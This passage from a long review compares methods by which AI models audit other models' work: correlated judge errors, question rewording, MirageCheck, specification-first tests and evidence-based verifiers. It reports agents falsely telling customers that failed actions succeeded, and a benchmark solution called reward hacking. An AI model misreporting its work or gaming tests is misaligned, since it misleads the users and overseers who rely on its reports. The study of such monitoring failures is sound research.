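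The GPQA figures may also contain more grading mistakes. The panel's majority answer was right only 36.9% of the time, while in the data that Zhang and colleagues reanalysed, a single answer from the older GPT-4.1 was right 47% of the time on the same question set. If the grading program marked other right answers wrong, it would have done so for several models on the same questions, making their errors look more correlated than they were.

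Unanimous errors also occurred outside science. They made up 4.0% of answers on 674 Olympiad problems and 14.3% on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. Liu attributes the 14.3% to the limited choice of answers, which makes wrong answers coincide. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA offers only four options.

#### How many independent votes a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss from shared errors as a number of votes. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their number of effective votes is

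*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Averaging the votes of *k* such judges removes as much random error as averaging the votes of this number of independent judges. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority label from the 100 people who had labelled each pair.

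The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Two more sets of questions gave 2.35 and 2.48. Kohli's figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8, so people also shared some errors with each other, but fewer than the models did.

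All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On the other two sets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when they could use the answer key.

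Some of these shared errors may be differences in interpretation. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagreed, and the models labelled too many pairs as contradictions. If people use "contradiction" more narrowly than the models do, every model would get the same pairs wrong without reasoning badly. But an auditor that misreads a word in the same way as the worker will still miss the error, as in the refund code.

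A panel can be useful even if it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, used 21 configurations of model judges that were worth about 2.6 votes, and the panel still outperformed each of its members. Kohli's panel may have gained less because its majority vote weighted the best and worst judges equally.

Both studies leave open how far the model family matters. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between those from different families. By Kohli's formula, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1.9 votes at the first correlation and 2.9 at the second. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that family mattered less. Its ten open models were worth 3.51 votes, and neither family, prompt style nor training seed alone explained their shared errors. On one set of preference data, the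 correlation was 0.19 higher within families than between them, but the ten judges were still worth only 3.36 votes.

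## Changing the question the auditor is asked

Most of the auditors so far had the same job, whichever model they ran on. They had to say whether an output was right, or list what was wrong with it. The shop can change that job and keep the model. It could put any of four questions to an auditor that has the request and the refund code:

- "Is this right?" The auditor reads both and gives a verdict.
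- "Solve it yourself and compare." The auditor writes its own refund function before it sees the worker's, then looks for differences.
- "What observation would show this to be wrong?" The auditor has to name a case in which a correct program and a faulty one behave differently. The customer whose valid refund claim the code rejected is such a case.
- "Which clause of the request does each step satisfy?" The auditor pairs the words of the request with lines of code. "Within 30 days" matches the comparison with 30, but "of delivery" matches nothing, because the function never reads a delivery date.

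An auditor asked "Is this right?" can use any criterion, so it may approve the code because it resembles other refund code. Another developer's model may do the same if it also tends to count from the purchase, as the worker does. When the worker's own model is asked instead to match clauses to lines of code, it only has to look for a delivery date, which the code doesn't contain. That check doesn't require knowledge of how shops count days.

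Changing the question can still fail. An auditor that shares the worker's habit may match "of delivery" to the order date and see no difference. If asked for a revealing observation, it may suggest an order placed 31 days ago, the test the worker already wrote. A new question helps only if answering it leads the auditor to something that depends on the disputed point.

### Stricter instructions and new information

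The easiest way to reword an audit is to ask for more severity. This may only lower the level of suspicion at which the auditor flags an output, so that it flags more wrong outputs and more right ones. Signal detection theory separates such a shift from a real improvement with the measure

*d*′ = *z*(recall) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80%). An auditor that catches 70% of wrong outputs and flags 20% of right ones has a *d*′ of 1.37. If a stricter prompt raises its recall to 85% and leaves *d*′ unchanged, its false alarm rate rises to 37%. An auditor that reached 85% recall with the old false alarm rate of 20% would have a *d*′ of 1.88, and it would need better information to do so.

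Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how an auditor's verdicts change when the prompt asks for more than a yes or no. They gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a fix if the answer was no. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, GPT-4o passed 19 buggy functions and rejected 184 correct ones with the yes-or-no prompt. With the longest prompt, it passed almost no buggy functions but rejected 451 correct ones, or about 14 additional false alarms for every additional bug caught.

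Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted less. On a set of 164 tasks, switching from the short prompt to the long one lowered its false acceptance rate from 2.4% to 0.6% and raised its false alarm rate from 26.2% to 36.0%. Its *d*′ rose from 2.6 to 2.9, but that difference depends on three buggy functions. The direction of the shift isn't predictable either. On the same tasks, asking Mistral Small for an explanation made it more lenient, raising false acceptances from 6.7% to 14.6% and lowering false alarms from 35.9% to 31.1%.

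Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct code. In 48.2% of the rejections, the model reported a fault in the logic, often without a checkable example. In 14.1%, it applied a requirement that nobody had stated. An auditor that had to quote the clause behind each complaint might apply fewer unstated requirements, though Jin and Chen did not test this.

The same trade-off appears when models check mathematical proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared three prompts on Olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. With the strictest prompt, which required a step-by-step check, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they also rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

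Without verified answers, a lower threshold for finding fault is easily mistaken for better judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton added three lines telling a model to be a "harsh but fair" evaluator, and the scores it gave fell on nearly every criterion. The scores also spread out more, which could mean the model was better at telling good texts from bad, but nobody had established which texts deserved the lower scores.

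Moving the threshold can still improve an audit. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested three models on step-by-step solutions after the models had been through an earlier round of audit and repair. They caught slightly fewer faulty solutions (by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points), but false alarms fell several times further. This leniency was an improvement because, in a sample from one model, about four in five of the original false alarms were fabrications. The shop could adjust its auditor in the same way, but no threshold will separate the refund code from correct code if both look equally sound to the auditor.

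### Answering again without seeing the answer

Chain-of-Verification, proposed by Dhuliawala and colleagues in 2023, is an early attempt to replace the general verdict with narrower questions. In the version that Jin and colleagues describe, a model drafts a response, plans questions that would check its facts, answers each in a separate context and then revises the draft. If a draft biography gives 1912 as a birth year, one question might be when the person was born, which the model would answer without the draft in its context. This removes the draft's influence on the answer, but it does not supply facts the model lacks, and the question may not be one that the draft and a plausible alternative would answer differently.

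In *Verification Mirage*, the study of small models and medical images described earlier, Jin and colleagues tested how much it helps to hide the answer from the auditor. Each model answered a question again in a new session without its first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count over 1,503 wrong answers, the models got 8.3% right on the second attempt.

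Comparing such an answer with the original is a poor audit. Averaged over the five datasets, re-solving accepted 90% of wrong answers, compared with 73% when the models were asked directly for a verdict. In the refund case, a model that always counts from the order date would write the same function twice and report that the two agree.

### One distinction that can fail

When the two answers do differ, the difference can show what to check. Jin and colleagues built a test on this idea for cases where a model had accepted an answer but gave a different one when it solved the question afresh. They used the two answers only to define the smallest visible difference between them. A new session then looked for that difference in the image without seeing either answer, and they applied a fixed rule to decide whether its observation supported the original answer.

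The check withdrew 23.9% of false acceptances (2,809 answers) and 12.1% of correct ones (1,064 answers). It was therefore selective, which a stricter threshold need not be, but the published rates imply that the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell only from about 57% to 54%.

A smaller experiment tested whether any additional fact would have helped as much. The auditors had to say whether a marked region lay, for instance, left or right of the middle of an image. They gave correct verdicts in 48.25% of attempts without help, in 44.25% when told the region's true vertical position, and in 57.25% when told its true horizontal position, the only one of the two that determined the answer. The positions came from human annotations, so the experiment measured how much a relevant fact helps an auditor that already has it, but didn't test whether a model can find such a fact by itself.

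### Contrast, Measure and Bind

Jin and colleagues turned the idea into a full procedure, MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that an ordinary audit has accepted. Every step runs on the worker's own model in a fresh context.

1. *Contrast.* The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. Suppose the original places a mass in the upper part of the lung and the new answer places it in the lower part. A session that sees both answers but not the image writes a neutral question about the difference, such as "How high in the lung does the mass lie?"
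2. *Measure.* Another session sees the image and this question but neither answer. It records what it observes, and nobody can change the record afterwards.
3. *Bind.* A last session receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. The original stays accepted only if this session picks it.

The new answer therefore has no vote. It helps to decide where to look, and the observation decides the verdict.

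The table compares four ways of auditing, with results averaged over six models and five datasets. The figures for right answers follow from the published false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies. "Findings first" is a method from earlier work in which the model lists its findings from the image before it receives the answer.

| Audit | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
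|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this right?" | 84% | 73% | 55.5% |
| Solve again and compare | 95% | 90% | 52.6% |
| Findings first | 74% | 59% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% | 61.2% |

The study gives inconsistent figures for the improvement. Its main table implies that the share of wrong answers accepted was 19.4 percentage points lower with MirageCheck than with the findings-first method, but the abstract gives 14.6. A breakdown by model matches the abstract and puts MirageCheck's false acceptance rate at about 45% and its balanced accuracy at about 60%.

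MirageCheck distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than the plain verdict does, with a *d*′ between 0.5 and 0.6 on these averages compared with about 0.4, so it is not just a stricter auditor. As a control, Jin and colleagues withdrew acceptances at random, supposedly as many as MirageCheck did, and balanced accuracy fell. Their published rates show that the control withdrew far fewer. The conclusion still holds, because any number of random withdrawals shrinks the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

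The number of calls does not explain the result either. On two datasets, a majority vote over nine plain verdicts accepted 76% of wrong answers, while MirageCheck accepted 56%. This comparison covers only the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method tested returned a verdict.

Changing the question helped more than fixing the order of the steps or hiding information between them. On one dataset, leaving out Contrast raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%. Letting the observer see both answers during Measure raised it by 3.0 points, and telling the last session which answer was the original raised it by 1.1 points, which was not significant.

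The description of the procedure does not cover what happens when the second answer repeats the first, as the re-solving test suggests it usually does when the first is wrong. Yet MirageCheck withdrew between 37% and 46% of the false acceptances. It also used 9.17 calls per answer on average, while the steps as described need about five. The working system therefore seems to do more than is described, and someone who built it from the description alone might get weaker results.

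Apart from needing more model calls, MirageCheck's main drawback is that it raises the share of correct answers rejected from about 16% to 38%. On the hardest dataset, it did not improve balanced accuracy. When Jin and colleagues used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the plain verdict. With MirageCheck it was almost unchanged at 41.3%, so the better verdicts prevented the decline but did not meaningfully raise accuracy.

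### Twelve questions about the same proof

None of these studies tested MirageCheck on code or text, but the proof-checking study shows that changing the questions can also help a larger model check written work. Naik and colleagues examined why GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes it repeated the faulty reasoning and endorsed it, and at other times it filled in a missing argument without reporting the gap.

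A coding agent then searched for prompts that would expose 140 known errors. One of the resulting prompts instructs the auditor to try to disprove every stated lemma with a small counterexample. Another, called "Proof Repair", has the auditor say what would have to change to make the proof correct, and the proof counts as wrong if any change is needed. This prompt makes use of the model's tendency to fill gaps silently.

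The most severe prompt, "Extreme Skeptic", found 108 of the 140 errors. All twelve prompts together found 137, and no single prompt found them all. Some of the gain would have come from repetition alone, because the auditors had twelve chances to find each error. But Naik and colleagues report that a varied set of prompts did better than one prompt run twelve times.

Individual prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. The final version therefore made twelve calls with eight different prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight of the calls accepted it. This raised balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% for the open models, including models the prompts had not been tuned for.

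"Proof Repair" is close to the request for a fix that made GPT-4o reject correct code. A developer can't tell from a question's wording whether it will add information or only shift the threshold, so they have to measure both error rates.

### The wording of the request

The clause question also requires the auditor to have the request. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had a model write tests for faulty programs. They changed only the part of its prompt about the specification, the statement of what the code should do, and kept the model, the number of tests and the repair process fixed. The tests exposed 27 of 30 bugs when the prompt gave the specification as a plain paragraph, and 2 of 30 when the model had to plan tests without it.

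The checklist form of the clause question may matter less than the words themselves, since a plain paragraph was enough. The experiment changed both the evidence and the question, so it doesn't show what pairing clauses with code adds for an auditor that already has the request. Repetition did not make up for a missing specification, since eight sets of tests written without it found far fewer bugs combined than one set written with it.

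### Tests that inherit a misreading

In the refund example, the worker's tests passed because they counted from the order date, as the code did. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests written after faulty code had a fault detection rate of only 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote for buggy code failed on that code and passed on the corrected version. Many of the others confirmed the bug as intended behaviour.

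*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, October 2026) explains why this happens. A worker reads a specification *S* and forms its own interpretation *Ŝ*, from which it writes both the program and the tests. If *Ŝ* differs from *S*, the program and the tests can agree with each other while both disagree with *S*. Having another agent do the testing helps only if that agent does not pick up *Ŝ* from the worker's code, explanation or tests.

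The proposed audit therefore has two phases. In Phase A, the auditor sees the specification and the name of the class or function, but not the code, and writes tests that nobody may change later. In Phase B, it reads the code and adds tests aimed at the code's weak points. For the refund function, a Phase A auditor would have to turn "within 30 days of delivery" into dates before seeing that the worker's code counts the 30 days from the order date.

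Sion and April tried this on three small Python services, including one for booking rooms. The worker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, built each service five times. They evaluated the tests on 46 faults planted in reference versions of the services.

| Author of the tests | Phases | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker | none | 85.1% | none |
| Same model, fresh context | A | 90.6% | 67,000 |
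| Same model, fresh context | B | 93.7% | 76,000 |
| Same model, fresh context | A and B | 95.4% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | A and B | 85.1% | 70,000 |

The worker's programs were correct in all 15 runs, so the problem that motivated the study, a misreading shared by a program and its tests, never occurred. The worker's tests did have gaps in coverage. In one service, for example, each payment carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The worker correctly tied the key to the user, but wrote no test that would fail if a later change tied it to the login session.

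Sion and April found that the worker's own model, working through both phases in a fresh context, detected 11 faults more often than the worker's tests did and one less often, with 34 ties. GPT-5.5 detected 13 faults less often than the same-model auditor did, and none more often. They conclude that a separate context strengthened the evidence more than a separate model did. They only conjecture that two sessions of one model may still share part of a misreading because they share their training.

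The finding is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The fresh auditor also had extra instructions, faulty variants of the program to test against, and many more tokens than went into the worker's tests. GPT-5.5 used just over half as many tokens as the same-model auditor. With only one pair of models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having a different developer from the effect of the model's ability. On one of the three services, the worker's tests did as well as the same-model auditor's.

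Reading the specification before the code also helped the auditor notice questions the specification left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification, and the same-model auditor raised two of them in most of the runs that began with Phase A. The worker, GPT-5.5 and the auditor that worked only with the code in view never raised either. An auditor of the refund request might similarly ask whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered.

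The tests also caused false alarms. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the auditors' tests contradicted the reference program because the tests themselves were wrong, not because of a defect in the test software. But a single failing test was enough to block a release, so the two-phase audit by the same model would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs.

### Model and question together

The table sorts the studies by whether the auditor used the same model as the worker and whether its task was something other than a general verdict or review.

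| | General verdict or review | Different question |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Jin and colleagues (plain verdicts on own answers); Song (Claude reviewing its own artifacts) | Jin and colleagues (re-solving, MirageCheck); Sion and April (tests from the specification) |
| Different model | Jin and colleagues (verdicts on other models' errors); Lu and colleagues; Song (outside reviewers) | Sion and April (tests by GPT-5.5) |

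The experiments of Jin and Chen and of Naik and colleagues do not belong here. Jin and Chen took their code from public test collections, and Naik and colleagues did not separate proofs by whether the auditor's model had written them.

The own-error odds ratios show that changing the model matters when the question is fixed, at least for small models. MirageCheck shows that changing the question also matters, even with the same model. The evidence in the right-hand column is much weaker because its only comparison between models is Claude Sonnet 5.5 against GPT-5.5.

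None of these studies has kept a different-model auditor fixed, changed its question and measured the effect on the worker's natural errors. None has tested all four combinations of auditor and question on the same outputs, so nobody knows whether the two gains add up. They may overlap if a sharper question already exposes most of the errors an outside model would catch. The clause question is also untested on its own, since no study has given every auditor the same request and code and asked only some to match the request's clauses to the code. The missing experiment would collect natural misreadings from two equally capable models and have each model audit both sets with both kinds of question, using the same evidence and number of calls.

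## Changing the evidence the auditor sees

Suppose the shop's auditor receives only the worker's message saying that refunds now close 30 days after delivery and that all tests pass. The auditor can check whether this account is coherent and matches the request, but not whether it is true, because the worker would have sent the same message whether or not the code reads a delivery date. Using another model or asking a sharper question doesn't change that. The auditor needs raw evidence, such as the code, the order records or the result of running the code on those records.

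Workers sometimes report success on tasks they have failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied 9,876 recorded runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or refunding a purchase. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they told the customer they had completed the action.

Advani had five models judge a sample of the runs with several prompts. No combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification. Most of the prompts included the agents' tool calls as well as their claims, but the judges still relied on the claims. Regardless of the outcome, they rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent used confident phrases such as "successfully".

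False claims of success made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where a simulated user could check the result independently. This check may explain the difference, though Advani notes that one domain with such a check isn't enough to establish that.

### Six agents and one planted defect

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how much an auditor loses by reading reports instead of raw evidence. The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps: certifying the raw material, manufacture, inspection, freight, intake by a distributor, and intake by a shop. An agent carried out each step and reported whether it had noticed a problem, what kind, at which step it suspected the problem had started, and what it had observed.

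Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. An auditor running on a different model then had to name the step where the defect entered. The defect appeared equally often at each of the five steps, so an auditor that always named the same step would be right 20% of the time. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini in one set of chains and on Claude Haiku 4.5 in the other, and the main auditor was Qwen3-30B.

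| Model running the agents | Auditor's accuracy from the agents' reports | Auditor's accuracy from raw documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

In 95% of episodes where the auditor read reports, it named a step that an agent had already suggested, so its accuracy depended on how good those suggestions were. When a record was missing, the GPT-4.1 mini agents blamed the first step 95% of the time, wherever the defect was. The Haiku agents' suggestions were much more informative.

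Arslan then sorted the episodes by whether any agent had named the true origin. In 59.5% of the episodes with GPT-4.1 mini chains, no agent had. The auditor was right in 4.1% of those episodes when it read the reports and in 60.3% when it read the raw documentation. With the reports, it did worse than random guessing because it kept choosing among wrong suggestions.

The equal averages for the Haiku chains combine two opposite effects. When an agent had named the true origin, the auditor did better with the reports than with the raw documentation (80.6% against 69.1%). When no agent had named it, the auditor did far worse with the reports (8.7% against 69.4%).

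The auditor also repeated false alarms. Arslan gave it orders without a defect, using a prompt that allowed for there being none. In 7,996 episodes where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor accused nobody. Where an agent had raised a false alarm, it blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of episodes with the GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with the Haiku agents. In the Haiku chains, it reported a defect more often after a false alarm (74.7%) than when there was a real defect (40.4%).

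### Deleting the suspected origin

Reports and raw documentation differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which difference misled the auditor. Arslan therefore deleted only one clause from the reports, "Suspected origin: step N". The auditor still received the rest of the prompt, including the agents' observations. This deletion removed only an opinion about the work, unlike Song's withholding of the request, which removed the standard for judging it.

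| Agents | True origin among their suggestions | Accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | no | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

All four changes were significant. When the GPT-4.1 mini agents were wrong, the auditor adopted one of their suggestions in 3.4% of episodes, down from 94.4%. The reports had contained enough information to find many of the defects, but the auditor had not used it when the reports also supplied a conclusion. The clause was not the only problem, since the auditor reached 45.2% without it, compared with 60.3% from raw documentation.

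Arslan ruled out several other explanations. The auditor declined to answer less often without the clause (26.2% of the time, down from 34.8%), so it did not gain by avoiding the difficult cases. Running both versions together instead of two days apart gave nearly the same result. Some agents mentioned the true origin elsewhere in their reports. Excluding those episodes left the gain for the GPT-4.1 mini chains unchanged and reduced the gain for the Haiku chains from 26.7 to 20.1 points.

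The deletion test was exploratory, and Arslan's preregistered hypothesis failed. Arslan had predicted that agents who share responsibility for reporting problems would be worse than individually responsible agents at telling defective orders from sound ones, and that the gap would widen as more companies divided up the six steps. Measured by Youden's *J*, the widening was 0.9 points for GPT-4.1 mini and −1.8 points for Haiku, and neither differed significantly from zero. This null result doesn't undermine the deletion test, which compares the same episodes with and without the clause.

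### When hiding the conclusion helps

Whether the clause should go depends on how often the agents are right. Arslan writes the net effect on accuracy as

Δ = Pr(wrong) × Δ(wrong) + Pr(right) × Δ(right),

where Δ(wrong) and Δ(right) are the changes in accuracy when the agents' suggestions are wrong and right. Take the two changes measured in the GPT-4.1 mini chains. If the agents name the true origin 40% of the time, deleting the clause adds 0.6 × 41.2 − 0.4 × 14.7 = 18.8 points. If they name it 90% of the time, the result is 0.1 × 41.2 − 0.9 × 14.7 = −9.1 points, so the shop would do better to keep the clause. The two effects cancel when the agents are right about 74% of the time.

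For the Haiku chains, the corresponding figure is about 75%, and their agents were right in about 73% of episodes. As the formula predicts, deleting the clause barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy (63.2% to 63.5%). In the GPT-4.1 mini chains, overall accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, about half the increase the formula predicts. The overall figures probably include episodes in which no agent suggested an origin, so there was no clause to delete.

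A developer can estimate the agents' reliability in advance from cases with verified answers. The developer also needs to measure the two changes in accuracy, because they don't carry over from one setting to another. Arslan repeated the test on a simulated software supply chain, where six vendors handled the steps from receiving source code to releasing the program, and this time fixed the plan before collecting data. Where the agents were wrong, deleting the clause raised accuracy from 6.8% to 54.5% in the GPT-4.1 mini chains and from 11.5% to 72.6% in the Haiku chains. Where they were right, accuracy changed by −1.7 and +4.0 points, neither of which was significant, apparently because the auditor could locate the defects in these records without help.

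Stronger auditors also followed wrong suggestions. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors in the original supply chain, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 points where the agents were wrong. Without the clause, GPT-5 still reached only 28.1% in the GPT-4.1 mini chains, below the weaker Qwen auditor's 45.2%. Where the agents were right, deleting the clause lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 17.5 to 30.0 points in the GPT-4.1 mini chains, but not significantly in the Haiku chains.

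Arslan recommends that agents record observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a developer can hide the conclusions from the auditor but still show them to others. MirageCheck similarly has one session record an observation without seeing either answer. Separating the two may also help human auditors, because an agent's summary can anchor their judgment too.

### Auditors that gather evidence themselves

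Even if the conclusion is removed from the worker's report, the auditor sees only what the worker included. An auditor with tools can also run the code, open the files or query the database.

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave model judges a web search and a code interpreter. The judges chose the better of two answers, so guessing would be right half the time. On 310 hard programming problems, tools raised the accuracy of a GPT-4o judge from 38% to 72%. The judges without tools did worse than guessing because they tended to prefer faulty code written by GPT-4 to correct solutions from the original collection. The judges that could run the code did not. Findeis and colleagues suggest that self-preference may explain the tendency.

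The benefit was less clear for long factual answers. With a simple prompt, web search raised a GPT-4o judge's score from 63% to 81%. But a more detailed prompt, which told the judge to write its own answer first, reached 78% without tools and only 80% with them. Testing the tools only with the simple prompt would therefore overstate their benefit, because better instructions could have provided most of the improvement.

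In some cases the tools did not help. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, a judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every judge with tools. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 mistakes on tasks the tools were not designed for. The judge had chosen the wrong tool in 9 of them and was wrong both with and without tools in 18. These judges ran on models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the effect sizes may not apply to current models.

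#### State and trace

An agent that works with files and accounts leaves two kinds of evidence. The *state* is the condition of those files and accounts when it finishes, including any documents it has saved. The *trace* is the log of its actions and its tools' outputs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies that it has updated the report. The saved report lists $1,147 of Amazon purchases, but the account data in the trace comes to $1,832.48. An auditor has to compare the state with the trace to find this error.

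Sanayei and colleagues compared five auditors on 100 episodes of such work by Claude Opus 4.8. People had judged 2,586 criteria for these episodes and found about 30% unmet. The F1 scores below measure how well each auditor identified the unmet criteria. They also built 637 pairs of episodes, one with a planted fault and one without. All the auditors in the table ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the differences between them come from their evidence and procedure.

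| Auditor | Evidence besides the final response | F1 on the 2,586 criteria | Planted faults detected | False alarms on clean episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | none | 0.65 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, extended | trace | not tested | 84% | 13% |
| Archipelago | state before and after | 0.92 | 58% | 50% |
| Gandalf | state | 0.92 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf, extended | state and trace | not tested | 74% | 7% |
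| Agent-as-a-Judge | state and trace | 0.52 | 78% | 42% |
| Sauron | state and trace | 0.96 | 97% | 2% |

Autorubric raised more alarms on clean episodes than on faulty ones when it saw only the agent's response. Its false alarm rate fell from 68% to 13% when it also saw the trace. Gandalf and Archipelago did almost as well as Sauron on the ordinary criteria but caught little more than half of the planted faults, many of which were visible only in the trace.

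Agent-as-a-Judge had the lowest F1 even though it could inspect both state and trace. Sanayei and colleagues developed Sauron, which puts stricter limits on how the auditor uses what it finds. An investigator looks up parts of the state and trace and must name the exact source of each claim it proposes to use. A separate step checks each claim against its source, and the investigator can base its verdict only on claims that pass.

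In separate tests, hiding the trace from Sauron lowered its F1 by 0.15, while skipping the check on claims lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the additional evidence. The comparison may overstate Sauron's advantage, because its developers planted the faults and mostly ran the competing auditors at their default settings.

Better evidence also doesn't settle what a requirement means. Sauron's judgments differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. All but three of these differences came from how the criterion was interpreted, and in 48 of them Sauron's interpretation was stricter.

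#### Choosing between finished runs

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how evidence affects an auditor's choices on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. For each task, the auditor had to choose the best of five recorded runs. On 53 tasks the choice made no difference because all five runs had passed or all had failed. On the other 36, GPT-5.6 Luna picked a successful run 24 times when it scored the transcripts and 30 times when it could inspect a reconstruction of the final files and run programs on them.

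The second method splits the audit among several sessions of the same model. One session lists the request's requirements without seeing anything the worker did, much like the first phase of Sion and April's audit. Other sessions propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result. Fixed rules then turn the results into a verdict. A run can't pass if the only evidence for it is the record of the worker's actions.

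The advantage of six tasks is smaller than it looks. Sun and colleagues quote earlier results in which a DeepSeek model that scored transcripts differently reached about 28 of 36. A task also counted as a success if a passing run tied for first place, which favours a method that sorts runs into a few verdicts over one that gives finely graded scores. Gathering the evidence took tens of minutes per run, while a worker needed about three minutes to produce the run.

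But running programs can expose faults that a benchmark's tests miss. On one task, the worker wrote a fast routine for finding the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of small matrices, and it got full marks on the benchmark. The auditor ran the routine on 4,083 matrices and found one, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the result violated a condition stated in the request. The benchmark's tests had checked answers for only one matrix of each size. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, meaning it exploits the test instead of doing the task, though it could also be an ordinary numerical bug.

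### Missing state and circular evidence

The six tasks on which Sun and colleagues' auditor chose badly show how evidence gathering can fail. On two of them, the auditor couldn't run the decisive check. One of the two required a program to outline cells in images, and testing it needed an image model the auditor didn't have. The auditor could only report that it had verified none of the five runs.

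On two others, the auditor accepted a faulty run after checking it against something the worker had made. In one, the worker had to recover data from a damaged database. The auditor compared the recovered data with the database the worker had repaired, so the two matched. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the same mistake. Terra avoided a similar one on a document-ranking task, where Luna had treated the worker's own ranking as the correct answer.

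The last two errors came from reading a requirement too literally. In one, the request named three Python libraries, and the auditor rejected a successful program because it also imported a standard module. Terra also rejected the program.

In Sanayei and colleagues' test, some planted faults were actions that appeared to succeed but never changed the state. The extended version of Autorubric had the trace but not the state, and it flagged these faults less often than the clean versions. Archipelago, which compares the state before and after, detected all of them without false alarms. Gandalf's extended version had both the trace and the state but still did slightly worse than chance, so the auditor also has to compare the two.

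Tests written by the worker are another form of circular evidence, since they can repeat its misreading of the task. *TDD-Agent* (2026) examined an agent that writes tests, runs them and revises both the code and the tests. In most of the agent's failures, the final code passed the tests it had written but failed the project's hidden tests.

Writing tests from the specification alone avoids copying errors from the code but doesn't guarantee good tests. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) took tests that four models wrote this way and ran them on correct human-written code and on wrong implementations of the same requests. Claude Fable 5's tests failed only 13.0% of the wrong implementations, and the correct code passed only 55.9% of its test suites. GLM-5.2's tests failed 83.5% of the wrong implementations, but the correct code passed only 42.2% of its suites. The results for wrong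 implementations are imprecise because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model. The results for correct code are firmer, and they show that when code failed a test, the test itself was often wrong.

In the refund case, an auditor that reruns the worker's tests will see them all pass again. The shop's order records are more useful if they include delivery dates, because the auditor can then run the function on claims made within 30 days of delivery and find that it rejects the customer who ordered on 1 March. If the records contain only order dates, running the code on every past order will not reveal this error.

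### Grading the evidence

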